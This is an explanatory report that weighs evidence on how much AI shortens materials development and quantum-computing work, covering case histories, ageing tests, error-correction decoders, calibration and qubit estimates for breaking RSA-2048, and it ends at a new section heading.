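NIST, the US standards agency, funded histories of two materials that record how long each stage took. One is Ferrium M54, a steel that the small company QuesTek designed by computer. NIST's *Materials Innovation Case Study* follows the steel until the US Navy had a set of hook shanks made from it. A hook shank is the bar that holds the hook an aircraft uses to catch a cable when landing on a carrier. The other material is Corning's Gorilla Glass 3, a scratch-resistant glass for phones.

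| Stage | M54 steel | Gorilla Glass 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Design (choose a composition) | less than 1 year | 4 months |
| Development (make and test it, settle the process) | 2.3 years | 7 months |
| Manufacturing (set up production) | 4.3 years | 3 months |
| Deployment (put it into the first product) | 1.3 years | 7 months |
| Whole path | 9 years, 2007 to 2015 | about 22 months, 2011 to 2013 |

QuesTek's databases and models gave it a composition within months, so even if AI had chosen one in a day, the path to use would have been less than a year shorter. After small test melts, QuesTek had another company make a batch of about 680 kilograms, and later a licensed steelmaker made three batches of 12 tons each. Many of the delays were not technical. QuesTek had to wait for funding rounds, and its partners had to fit the trials in between their regular orders. Machining also caused problems,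 because the finished parts were thin enough to vibrate and harder than the steel used in an earlier machining study. Prototypes lasted more than twice as long as parts made from the old steel.

Corning did nearly everything itself. It made the new glass in a production-scale furnace during development, so customers tested samples made by the real process. It had also made two earlier versions of the glass. Phone glass needs no certification, which often takes a year or more for parts that carry loads. Neither company had to build a plant for its first product. A material that needs a new plant will take longer because of permits, construction and the first months of faulty output.

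The measured length of a project also depends on which milestone marks its end. QuesTek first sold M54 after four years and obtained formal qualification after seven, and the first set of production parts was ready after nine. A company release on the aerospace site Airframer gives six years to a fully qualified alloy, compared with a typical 10 to 20 years for flight-critical parts. Somebody who compared the first sale of one alloy with the first production parts of another could therefore find a two-fold acceleration even if both alloys had taken equally long to develop.

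### Tests that take years

Ageing tests are the hardest stage to shorten. One example is asphalt mixed with a little graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Andre Geim, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on graphene, said in October 2026 that the addition makes asphalt about 30% more expensive but could roughly double its durability, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. A road would then need resurfacing every 10 to 15 years instead of every 5 to 7, he said. The direct way to check this is to build a road and wait to see how long it lasts. Waiting is also the direct way to test outdoor corrosion, the slow stretching of hot turbine blades, and car batteries that should last a decade.

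Engineers often speed up ageing with heat. If a harmful reaction has an energy barrier E, raising the absolute temperature from T₁ to T₂ multiplies its rate by

exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where k is Boltzmann's constant. With a barrier of 0.6 eV, going from 25 °C to 60 °C makes the reaction about 12 times faster, so ten months in an oven correspond to ten years of use. But if the reaction that actually ruins the material has a barrier of 0.4 eV, the factor is only about 5, and the same test covers little more than four years. Heat can also start reactions that would never happen in normal use.

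AI could shorten some of these tests by predicting the final result from early data. A 1,000-cycle battery test that takes 24 weeks, for example, completes its first 100 cycles in 17 days. If a model could predict a cell's lifetime from those cycles, a team would save about five months each time it changed the design. But the prediction could be wrong for lithium-sulfur cells, because their capacity loss speeds up later and a model trained on lithium-ion cells might not predict that. Such predictions are therefore safer for rejecting weak candidates than for approving the final one.

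Certification is also slow, in this case because it requires many samples. Aircraft designers need a strength value that almost every piece of the metal will exceed. Under the strictest standard, engineers must be 95% confident that at least 99% of pieces are stronger than the stated value. If they make no assumptions about how strength varies and use their weakest specimen as the limit, they need 299 specimens, because the chance that all 299 come from the strongest 99% of pieces is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Specimens from the same production lot also tend to be alike, so the US handbook of aerospace metals requires specimens from ten lots.

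At this stage, QuesTek achieved the best-documented saving from prediction in an industrial project. It combined data from only three production batches with a computer analysis to predict the strength limits that ten lots would give. Because of the prediction, the Navy agreed to pay for three hook shanks and test them before the steel had handbook approval. QuesTek still needed the full data for approval, but work on the parts could begin earlier. NIST doesn't estimate how many months this saved. The method is older than today's AI, which could make similar predictions for more materials if it had enough data.

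### Where else AI could save time

Spurgeon and colleagues suggest using software to control manufacturing processes. For example, an optical probe could measure the light a semiconductor gives off as it grows, and software could adjust the conditions immediately. Otherwise, a team may not discover that a batch is bad until it has finished and tested it. The researchers also want software to account for cost, durability and existing factory equipment when it first chooses a material. They describe a research programme and don't report how much time it has saved.

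Formulation (finding the right mixture of ingredients for a product) is a good task for AI because each test is short and there are many combinations. Khan reports that Dunia Innovations, the company that ran the supercapacitor tests, also used machine learning to find catalyst inks for making hydrogen "within months". There is no figure for how long the company would have needed without machine learning.

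Early warnings about failure could be worth more than faster design. *Economic Analysis of National Needs for Technology Infrastructure* (Scott, Walsh and colleagues, 2018), which draws on interviews with more than 120 industry experts for NIST, estimates that companies start 9.8 projects for every new material they bring into use, and that 2.9 of these reach development. A year of development costs about 4 times as much as a year of design, and a year of manufacturing work about 17 times as much. A model that identified a hopeless material before the manufacturing stage would therefore save a lot of money that the company could spend on better candidates. This would be true even if the successful material took just as long to bring into use.

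### The plan to halve the time

In 2011, before modern AI existed, the US government launched the Materials Genome Initiative to shorten the whole path. It funded shared databases, simulation software and closer cooperation between computational and experimental researchers. The National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011) put the usual time from initial research to first use at 10 to 20 years and set a goal of cutting it by more than half. Its example was the lithium-ion battery, which took 20 years to go from a laboratory concept in the mid-1970s to wide use. The plan already identified ageing as a weakness of simulation, because researchers could measure how atoms vibrate over picoseconds but could not use those measurements to predict wear over years.

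China adopted similar goals. In December 2026 Zhang Zengzhi, secretary-general of the Chinese Materials Research Society, said that after more than a decade, materials developers around the world had still not generally halved either development time or cost (Zhan). Zhang is optimistic about AI and thinks people now have such high hopes for it because of this failure.

*Materials Informatics* (2026), a review of AI in the field, is much more favourable. It reports that the initiative helped cut the time to discover new materials from over two decades to under ten years. But the initiative's own baseline was 10 to 20 years, so part of the reported improvement comes from the review's use of a longer one. The review's figures are also for discovery, while Zhang discusses the path to engineering use.

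Individual successes don't settle the question either. NIST's *Data Driven* credits data and modelling with cutting the development time of new jet-engine alloys at General Electric from the usual 15 years to nine, a 1.7-fold acceleration, and with producing market-ready metals for the Apple Watch in about two years. The M54 history calls that steel an example of meeting the initiative's goal because its development took less than ten years, but QuesTek started work on it in 2007, four years before the initiative began. People also write histories of successful projects more often than of failed ones, and NIST notes that time to market varies greatly with the material, its use and the industry. A fair test would need start and end dates for many materials, all measured to the same end point.

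The experts whom Scott and colleagues interviewed estimated that the time to market was 10.2 years on average, and thought that better data, models and production facilities could reduce it to 6.6, a speedup of about 1.5 times. These estimates date from 2018, and AI has improved enormously since then. But many of those 6.6 years would go to manufacturing and deployment, where AI can help less.

Friedersdorf and Warren, two officials who helped run the initiative, say in *Accelerating Materials Innovation* (2025) that it succeeded most in fields with mature theory and software, above all metals. Metals engineers have spent 50 years improving a method for calculating which crystals form in an alloy. It also helped to start close to a known material, because further away the data run out and getting more requires experiments. They expect AI to provide fast substitutes for slow simulations, and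 robots to supply some of the missing data.

Companies also have to be willing to use the results. According to FedTech's *AI Goes Deep Ep. 1*, a 2026 podcast with Warren, big manufacturers have still not adopted the initiative's methods, and their caution is rational. A manufacturer that replaces a proven alloy with a predicted one saves some money if the prediction is right, but may have to recall every product if it is wrong.

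### The study that MIT disowned

In late 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) seemed to provide the best evidence yet on AI in industrial materials research. It described a large American company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials. The company supposedly introduced the tool in three waves from May 2022 and assigned teams to the waves at random, so that teams with the tool could be compared with those still waiting. The paper claimed that scientists with AI discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that prototypes using new materials rose by 17%. It also claimed that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little. Nature and others covered the findings, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data*.

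In May 2025 MIT, where Toner-Rodgers had been a doctoral student, disowned the paper. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) said that, after an internal review, the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the website that hosted it. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent economists thanked in the paper, had reported their concerns to MIT and said that nobody should rely on the findings.

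MIT did not publish the details of its review, to protect student privacy, so outsiders can't tell from its statement what was wrong. Neither the figures nor their withdrawal is evidence about whether AI helps. Even accurate figures would have left out the later stages, because the paper stopped at prototypes, which can take years or decades to reach the market.

The remaining evidence is much weaker. It consists of histories of single materials, estimates from interviews, and companies' reports about their own projects. The comparisons by Adesiji and colleagues measure how many experiments software saves within a search, not how many useful materials a whole laboratory produces. The study design that Toner-Rodgers described is still a good one. A company that plans to give all its scientists a new AI tool could choose at random which teams get it first, then count the materials that customers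 are still buying five years later.

### Faster alloys and missing breakthroughs

Without such a study, the debate relies heavily on expert opinion. In Zhan's article, Snyder talks about alloys in six months to three years instead of 20 years, and Novoselov talks about the lack of a major breakthrough. They seem to be referring to different stages.

Snyder describes engineers balancing strength, corrosion resistance, cost and ease of manufacture. That corresponds to design and development, which took QuesTek three years for M54, from 2007 to 2009, without today's AI. So three years is believable for these stages, and AI may well reduce them to six months. But QuesTek then needed six more years, and 20 years sounds more like the whole path to a part in use. If so, Snyder's comparison makes the acceleration look much larger than it is.

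Novoselov could mean that AI has not yet produced an important material that people use. That would be weak evidence about AI, because there hasn't been enough time. A crystal that GNoME predicted in November 2023 would reach the market in early 2034 if it took the average 10.2 years. Graphene, which Geim and Novoselov isolated in 2004, is still in the early stages of commercial use, and Geim expects more graphene materials to enter daily life over the next 15 years.

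However, Novoselov was speaking about discovery, and a great discovery can be obvious long before it is useful. Research on graphene won the Nobel Prize six years after the material was isolated, when hardly anyone was using it. A comparable material from AI could have caused similar excitement in the laboratory by now, so on this reading its absence does count against the more ambitious claims. That absence is also compatible with Snyder's account, because most of the faster alloy development starts from known families of metals, where the models have the most data, while a discovery like graphene would probably have to come from an area where they have very little.

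## AI in building and running quantum computers

Much of the work of making a quantum computer, like that of making a new material, is physical. But the machine also needs ordinary software to correct its errors and tune its controls. Researchers have used AI to measurably improve both, although the largest recent improvements came mostly from better hardware.

### How error correction works

Error correction spreads one protected qubit, known as a logical qubit, over several hardware units, known as physical qubits.

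An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of flipping, the vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time, because at least two copies have to flip. A quantum computer can't do this, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and reading a qubit destroys its combination of 0 and 1.

Instead, the machine makes check measurements, which compare qubits without revealing any qubit's value. Suppose a logical qubit is spread over three physical qubits, A, B and C. One check tests whether A and B agree, and another tests whether B and C agree. If only the first check finds a disagreement, A has probably flipped. If only the second does, it was probably C, and if both do, it was probably B. Real codes need another kind of check, because noise can also disturb the relation between a qubit's two amplitudes. The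 checks are sometimes wrong, so the machine repeats them in cycles.

The code distance, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without any check detecting them. A code of distance d can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors, as *Logical quantum processor based on reconfigurable atom arrays* explains, so a code with d = 7 can correct three. In the surface code, the most common design for superconducting chips, a logical qubit uses a square grid of d² data qubits and d² − 1 more qubits to make the checks, for a total of 97 when d = 7.

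A larger code can correct more errors, but it also has more parts that can fail. It helps only if the physical error rate, p, is below a threshold, p_th, which is usually between 0.1% and 1% per operation. Below the threshold, the logical error rate per cycle, ε, approximately follows

ε ∝ (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Raising d by 2 therefore divides the logical error rate by a factor called Lambda (Λ), which is roughly p_th/p. If the physical error rate is half the threshold, Λ is about 2. If it is above the threshold, Λ is less than 1, and adding qubits increases the logical error rate.

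### How many qubits Willow would need

*Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2023) reports that Google's larger code, with d = 5, narrowly outperformed the average code with d = 3. A year later, Google's researchers showed a clear benefit from larger codes on Willow, a superconducting chip with 105 qubits. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reports a Λ of 2.14 and a logical error rate of 0.143% per cycle at d = 7. The logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit.

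Willow's error rate of 0.143% per cycle is still far too high for long calculations. It would have to fall by a factor of 1,430 to reach one error in a million cycles. Each increase of 2 in the code distance d divides the error rate by Λ = 2.14, so nine increases would reduce it by a factor of only 941, and ten by about 2,014. Ten increases would raise d from 7 to 27, which takes 2d² − 1 = 1,457 physical qubits for one logical qubit, or about as many as 14 Willow chips hold.

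| Λ | Distance needed | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.14 | 27 | 1,457 |
| 3 | 21 | 881 |
| 10 | 15 | 449 |

All three rows start from Willow's error rate at d = 7 and assume Λ stays constant as the code grows. Google's 2021 paper *Exponential suppression of bit or phase errors with cyclic error correction* said that practical machines would need a Λ of about 10.

Raising Λ therefore saves a lot of hardware. According to the Willow researchers, halving the physical error rate would reduce the logical error rate at d = 27 by four orders of magnitude (2¹⁴ ≈ 16,000). AI can lower the physical error rate through better tuning, or correct more of the errors that remain.

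### Decoders that learn

The decoder is the classical program that uses the check results to work out which errors occurred. Many combinations of errors can produce the same results, so it has to find the most likely one. A chain of errors changes the checks at its two ends, so the standard method for the surface code, called matching, pairs up the changed checks in the most plausible way. Matching is fast, but the simple version treats errors as independent, which they often aren't on a real chip.

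A neural decoder learns the patterns from examples. *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trains one. A simulator produces many millions of experiments with random errors. The network takes the checks from each experiment as input and predicts whether the logical qubit has flipped. The simulator also provides the correct answer, so the training program can adjust the network after each mistake. Training begins mostly with small codes and short experiments and moves on to larger codes. The researchers then train the network further on simulations fitted to one chip, and finally on data from the chip itself. They know the right answer for the chip data because they prepared the logical qubit in a known state.

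AlphaQubit, the neural decoder in the Willow experiment, achieved the 0.143% error rate. The best matching method achieved 0.171%, with a Λ of 2.04, so AlphaQubit left about 16% fewer logical errors. Reaching one error in a million cycles would take d = 29 and 1,681 qubits with the matching method, and about 13% fewer qubits with AlphaQubit.

But AlphaQubit was too slow to use while the computer was running. It needed 24 microseconds per cycle, and the chip finished a cycle every 1.1 microseconds. Some logical operations depend on earlier results, so the computer has to wait for the decoder before it can continue. While it waits, it must keep running checks, and the decoder has to process those before the next such operation. If the decoder starts with one millisecond of data, the first wait lasts about 22 milliseconds, the second almost half a second, and the third about ten seconds.

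Its successor, AlphaQubit 2, comes in two versions. The full version is 9.6 times as fast as the original at d = 11, and a smaller version for real-time use is 6 times as fast as the full one. Senior and colleagues timed the new decoder on a newer chip, which may account for part of the gain over the original. The smaller version takes less than 1 µs per cycle for surface codes up to d = 11. At that distance it makes about twice as many logical errors as the full version, but still fewer than other decoders fast enough for real-time use. The tests used simulated data and recordings from Willow.

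A decoder that processes each cycle in under 1 µs can still take much longer to produce a result, because it works on many cycles at once. Senior and colleagues report delays of up to 500 µs. The ordinary real-time decoder in Google's 2024 experiments took 63 µs on average at code distance 5.

*Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) describes a neural decoder that splits the check data into pieces and processes them at the same time. It is fast enough for d = 25 on a single AI chip, but the researchers trained it only up to d = 7, so they have not shown how accurate it is on large codes.

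Neural decoders need a lot of training to be accurate on large codes. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the resources needed for training rise with the size of the code and that these decoders have limited ability to adapt to different kinds of noise. AlphaQubit 2 adapts better than this suggests, since it worked across at least a sixteen-fold range of noise strength without retraining. But a change in noise strength may be easier to handle than a new kind of error.

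### Fast decoders that do not learn

Companies often announce that a graphics processor (GPU) is correcting a quantum computer's errors. This does not necessarily involve AI, because GPUs can run any kind of decoder, though they also run language models. In *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms* (2026), for example, operators can switch the GPU between a lookup table, a conventional algorithm and a neural network.

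The most prominent recent example used a decoder with rules written by people, not learned through training. In December 2026 the company Quantinuum connected its 98-qubit computer Helios to an NVIDIA GPU. Helios stores quantum information in trapped ions, which are electrically charged atoms. *Real-time decoding of quantum kirigami for fast computation with a high-rate code* (Potter, 2026) states that the GPU ran belief propagation with ordered-statistics decoding. In belief propagation, the program repeatedly updates its estimate of how likely each error is until the estimates agree with the checks. If they never agree, ordered-statistics decoding solves a set of equations to find a likely combination of errors that fits the checks.

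The experiment is still an advance in running quantum computers. It used a code that fits eight logical qubits into 30 physical ones, which makes decoding harder. According to Quantinuum's announcement, reproduced by Ur Rehman in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (2026), the calculation contained seven points at which the next operation depended on the decoder, giving 2⁷ = 128 possible paths, and the decoder returned its result in time at each one. In a separate test, decoding reduced the error rate per layer of operations from 10.79% to 0.719%. This 15-fold reduction measures the benefit of error correction and does not compare the GPU with other processors. EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding for Quantum Fault Tolerance* (2026) adds that the company did the final decoding for its most complex test afterwards.

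How fast a decoder must be depends on the type of qubit. A cycle takes about 1 µs on a superconducting chip and about a millisecond or more with trapped ions or neutral atoms. An ordinary computer may be enough for the slower machines. Ivezic (2026), in *IonQ's Real-Time Decoder Runs on a Single Laptop CPU*, reports that twelve laptop cores kept pace with a simulated ion-trap computer of 408 logical qubits. For superconducting chips, engineers can build the decoding algorithm into an FPGA, a chip whose circuits they can configure for one task. *Real-time BP decoding of a high-rate QEC code* (2026) describes such a decoder, which uses belief propagation. Communication over its external connection takes 34 µs, but the researchers expect that a faster connection would bring the total delay close to the microsecond these chips need.

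Ordinary computing can speed up research on decoders too. Researchers have to simulate a decoder on many codes and noise levels before they can trust it. *Scaling Pêlagos* (2026) cites a study of 312 such experiments that would have taken one GPU about 45 years but took less than 20 days on 1,024 GPUs. Dividing 45 years by 1,024 gives 16 days, so the speedup came from using more chips.

Decoding speed has not held back the best demonstrations so far, because researchers can record the error checks and decode them later. It will become a bottleneck when people want to run long calculations, but by then learned and conventional decoders may both be fast enough. Learned decoders will be worth training if they stay more accurate at the same speed.

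### Tuning the machine

The signals that control qubits are analogue. A single operation may require a microwave pulse with the right frequency, strength and shape. The best settings drift as temperatures change or defects in the material shift. Finding good settings is called calibration, and engineers usually do it through a series of small experiments that each adjust a few settings.

Software already automates much of this work, so the alternative to AI is usually existing software rather than manual tuning. For example, researchers ran random circuits on 78 qubits of an IBM chip through IBM's normal cloud service, with no calibration specific to the test (*Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, 2026).

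*Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025), by Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind, tests whether AI can improve on a machine that experts have already tuned. Its AI program makes small random changes to more than a thousand settings on a Willow chip at once. It runs error correction with each set of changes and counts how often the checks detect an error. Then it moves the settings towards the combinations with fewer detected errors and repeats. The checks near a qubit depend mainly on the settings for that part of the chip, which helps the program identify which changes made a difference.

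Reinforcement learning reduced logical errors by about 20% after extensive tuning by experts. With AlphaQubit 2 as the decoder, the logical error rate at a code distance of 7 fell to 0.077% per cycle, compared with 0.143% in 2024. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of that drop, because the team combined it with other improvements.

An improvement that cuts logical errors by 20% in a small code may cut them by more in larger codes. The team measured the 20% reduction at d = 5, where the formula for the logical error rate implies that it corresponds to about 7% fewer physical errors. At d = 27, 7% fewer physical errors would mean about 65% fewer logical errors.

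The gain was much larger for magic states, which are specially prepared states that a quantum computer uses up to perform certain essential operations. The Google team reports that reinforcement learning improved both their error rate and the share of attempts worth keeping by about a factor of ten.

The program can also track drift. When the team deliberately changed some settings over time, the logical error rate was 2.4 times as stable with reinforcement learning as without it, and 3.5 times as stable when the program adjusted the decoder too. In these experiments, the computer repeated a short test. The team only simulated adjustments during a long calculation, where trying a bad setting could harm the result. The simulations suggest this would work for slow drift, but not for sudden disturbances such as the impact of a high-energy particle.

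Continuous tuning could save time by avoiding stops for recalibration, but the study does not report how many hours it saved. The saving may be small on present machines. In Google's 2024 experiments, researchers repeated a test 16 times over 15 hours and recalibrated the chip after every fourth run. Error rates were not appreciably lower just after recalibration than just before. The benefit should be greater for future calculations that take days or months.

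AI could also help design chips, because engineers simulate circuits before making them, and coding agents can write and run those simulations. Measured savings are hard to find, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose each version of a chip takes 4 weeks to design, 12 to fabricate, and 4 to cool, calibrate and test. If AI halves the design time and saves one week of calibration, a version takes 17 weeks instead of 20, a speedup of 1.18. If better simulations instead reduced the number of versions from five to three, at 20 weeks each, the project would take 60 weeks instead of 100, a speedup of 1.67. As with batteries, avoiding a round of physical work would help more than preparing for it faster.

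### The hardware in late 2026

Helios has the lowest logical error rates. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured Λ of about 12 for information stored on Helios with the colour code, which needs fewer qubits than the surface code at the same distance.

| Distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Logical qubits tested at once | Logical errors per million cycles |
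|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 6 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 2 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 1 | 5 |

The last figure comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles, so the true rate could easily be between 3 and 9 errors per million cycles. If Λ stays at 12, a code with d = 9 would have about 0.4 errors per million cycles and use 121 physical qubits, compared with the 1,457 that Willow would need to get below one error per million. But each cycle on Helios takes at least a thousand times as long as on Willow.

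Much of this improvement came from correcting ions that had left the two states representing 0 and 1. Such an ion ends up in one of six other states and then spreads errors to its neighbours. Lavasani and colleagues used laser pulses to return these ions to the right states, which made the logical error rate 4 times lower at d = 3 and 8 times lower at d = 5. The pulses took no extra time because the machine applied them while it was cooling and moving ions.

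The record did not depend on AI, because an ordinary search algorithm called Tesseract decoded the data. The team also tried two neural decoders, which gave a Λ of 7 and 8. The gap with Tesseract is mostly due to d = 5, where Tesseract failed 17 times and the neural decoders failed 37 and 29 times. At d = 7, one neural decoder failed three times, the same as Tesseract. Tesseract is usually too slow for real-time use, but another ordinary algorithm, Frontier, matched its accuracy and could keep up with Helios.

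The neural decoders might do better with more realistic training data. Lavasani and colleagues trained them only on simulated data, which may not include every type of error in the real machine. They say collecting large amounts of training data from an ion trap is difficult, so slow hardware can limit AI as well as other research.

Storing logical qubits accurately is easier than computing with them accurately. For operations on two logical qubits at d = 5, Helios made about 70 errors per million, compared with 950 without encoding. It doesn't have enough qubits to test such operations at d = 7. In *Quantum error correction ushers quantum into the data center* (Stevens, 2026), Quantinuum's chief executive, Rajeeb Hazra, contrasted five errors in a million operations with one in 1,000 two years earlier, a 200-fold improvement. But five in a million is the error rate for storage. With the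 rate for operations, the improvement would be about 14-fold.

Better codes also reduce the number of qubits needed. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026), researchers stored two logical qubits in 10 physical qubits and then in 20 on Helios, and the larger code had 4.5 times fewer logical errors. They also removed unnecessary operations while the program ran, which shortened each run by 23%.

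Some experiments use many more logical qubits with less protection. IBM and the University of Chicago announced one in July 2026. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it used 70 logical qubits, with error rates about a tenth of the physical ones. The computer carried out 2,415 two-qubit operations in a calculation that took about 15 minutes. IBM declared that the era of quantum advantage had begun, meaning that quantum computers can now do things ordinary ones can't. But *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) reports that researchers soon calculated the exact probabilities of all the results on ordinary computers. This was easier than expected because the 70 qubits were arranged in a line. The task was also a test of the machine rather than a useful calculation.

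| Result | Main improvement | Contribution from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Willow, 2024 | Better fabrication and longer-lived qubits | Neural decoder removed about 16% of logical errors |
| Willow, 2025 | Tuning and decoding | Reinforcement learning removed about 20% more; AlphaQubit 2 decoded the record |
| IBM and Chicago, July 2026 | Encoding of 70 qubits | None reported |
| Helios, October 2026 | Laser pulses for ions in the wrong state | None in the best result |
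| Helios, December 2026 | Compact code with live decoding on a GPU | None in the decoder |

The table may understate AI's role, because papers on quantum hardware rarely mention whether AI helped write the control software. Coding agents may have helped engineers finish some of these projects sooner. Finding out would require project records like the ones METR examined at Anthropic.

### What AI does not shorten

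To confirm a very low error rate, researchers have to wait for errors. Many useful calculations would require a rate of one error in 10 billion cycles, and at that rate, seeing 100 errors takes a trillion cycles. A superconducting chip would need about 13 days. An ion trap with one cycle per millisecond would need 32 years, or four months if it tested 100 logical qubits at once. Lavasani and colleagues therefore expect that researchers will have to estimate such rates indirectly. AI could help develop these methods, but somebody would still have to check them against real machines.

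Rare faults take a long time to study for the same reason. Google's researchers ran a simpler code on a 72-qubit chip for 5.5 hours and saw six bursts of errors, each affecting about 30 neighbouring qubits. These bursts kept the error rate from falling below about one in 10 billion, however large the code was. The team did not know what caused them. Recording 100 more bursts would take about four days of machine time, and testing a possible remedy might require a new chip. Earlier chips had worse bursts about every ten seconds, which the team attributes to high-energy particles. Redesigning the superconducting junctions solved that problem, but testing the new design required fabricating new chips.

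Microscopic defects in the material are a related problem, because they can absorb energy from a superconducting qubit and they change over time. Software can predict some of these changes and choose settings that avoid the defects, as Google's did in 2024, but one defect still changed faster than the forecasts. Removing the defects would require cleaner materials and better manufacturing. Progress in materials science could therefore help quantum computing, although a better material would have to go through the same slow steps of fabrication and testing.

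Cooling and wiring also take time. Superconducting chips operate at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, and a large refrigerator can take days to reach that temperature. If a connection inside the refrigerator fails, engineers have to warm the system up, repair it and cool it again. Each qubit needs control signals from outside, so a machine with thousands of qubits needs far more cables, or new electronics that work in the cold without producing much heat.

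Trapped ions don't need wires to each qubit, but they need precise lasers and have to move. On Helios, operations between two ions account for an estimated 43% of the error budget, and errors that occur while ions wait or move account for another 36%. To reduce these errors, engineers need steadier lasers and better traps. AI may suggest designs or settings, but suppliers have to make the parts, and technicians have to install and align them.

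Companies have to raise money for all of this before they have a useful machine to sell. Quantinuum, for example, listed its shares on the Nasdaq in June 2026. With more money, a company can fabricate several chip designs in parallel and buy more refrigerators, which may shorten a project more than faster software would. But more money can't shorten the fabrication of a single chip in the same way, and if each design depends on test results from the last one, the company still has to wait for those results.

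## AI in quantum algorithms and theory

Better algorithms, circuits and error-correcting codes can make quantum computers useful sooner by letting a smaller machine do the same calculation. Designing them requires no fabrication or cooling, so AI can do a larger share of this work than of hardware development.

### How many qubits it takes to factor a large number

The best-studied example is breaking RSA-2048, a common form of encryption that is secure only as long as nobody can factor a number of about 617 digits. In 1994, Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that factors a number by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, the algorithm can use the remainders when powers of 2 are divided by 15, which are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 and so on. The pattern repeats every four steps. The power halfway through the first cycle is 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3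 and 5, are the factors of 15. For larger numbers, these neighbours usually aren't factors themselves but share a factor with the number being factored. The pattern for RSA-2048 is far too long to list, but a quantum computer can work on all the powers in superposition and make the amplitudes cancel except for those that reveal the pattern's length.

Calculating the powers takes most of the resources. Researchers count the logical qubits and Toffoli gates this step needs, then estimate how many physical qubits would be necessary. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit only if two others are both 1. These gates are resource-intensive because they use up magic states.

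*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that the task would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut that estimate more than 20-fold with the same assumptions about the hardware. Further designs followed in 2026, including those in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues) and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues).

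| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Type of qubit | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Superconducting | under 1 million | under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Superconducting | about 100,000 | nearly a month |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | Neutral atoms | about 102,000 | 97 days |
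| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | Superconducting "cat" qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

From 2019 to 2025, the number of logical qubits fell from about 6,200 to about 1,400, and the number of physical qubits per logical qubit fell from about 3,200 to under 700. Since then the number of logical qubits has hardly changed. The design by Pappalardo and colleagues uses 1,433, but needs only about 16 physical qubits for each.

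That low figure depends on hardware nobody has built. A cat qubit stores information in an electromagnetic field in a way that makes one of the two main kinds of error very rare, so a simpler error-correcting code can deal with the other. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the cat-qubit company Alice & Bob, assume the rare error happens to a qubit about once in 100 years, far less often than anyone has measured. If it happened once an hour, they would need about 45,000 qubits.

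The other small designs also make demanding assumptions. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), *The Pinnacle Architecture* requires connecting each superconducting qubit to ten others, some of them far away on the chip. The paper considers a machine with half a million qubits and only four connections per qubit more feasible for breaking elliptic-curve encryption, an easier target than RSA-2048. The 10,000 qubits in the title of the paper by Cain and colleagues are also for elliptic curves. Cain and colleagues estimate that RSA-2048 would need at least 11,000 qubits, but a machine that small would do its Toffoli gates one at a time. At roughly 80 milliseconds each, the 6.4 billion gates in Gidney's circuit would take 16 years. Existing quantum computers typically have only hundreds of qubits (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

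AI had little to do with the earlier reductions. Gidney attributes the 2025 estimate mainly to three ideas published in 2023 and 2024: approximate arithmetic with many small primes, denser storage for idle qubits, and a way to make magic states with fewer resources. AI played a larger part in 2026, but nobody has measured its contribution. Members of Cain's team told TIME (2026) that AI was "instrumental" in developing their algorithm, but did not say how much time it saved. Pappalardo and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to review their text and code, help rewrite some sections, and make some of the figures.

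Progress was already fast without AI. According to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026), the estimated number of physical qubits needed to factor a 2048-bit RSA integer fell from about a billion in 2010 to about a million in 2025, which means it halved every year and a half. The estimate then fell another ten-fold in the nine months to February 2026, a drop that would have taken about five years at the old rate. But this comparison exaggerates the acceleration, because the new designs assume better-connected hardware and some take much longer to run.

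### Searching for smaller circuits

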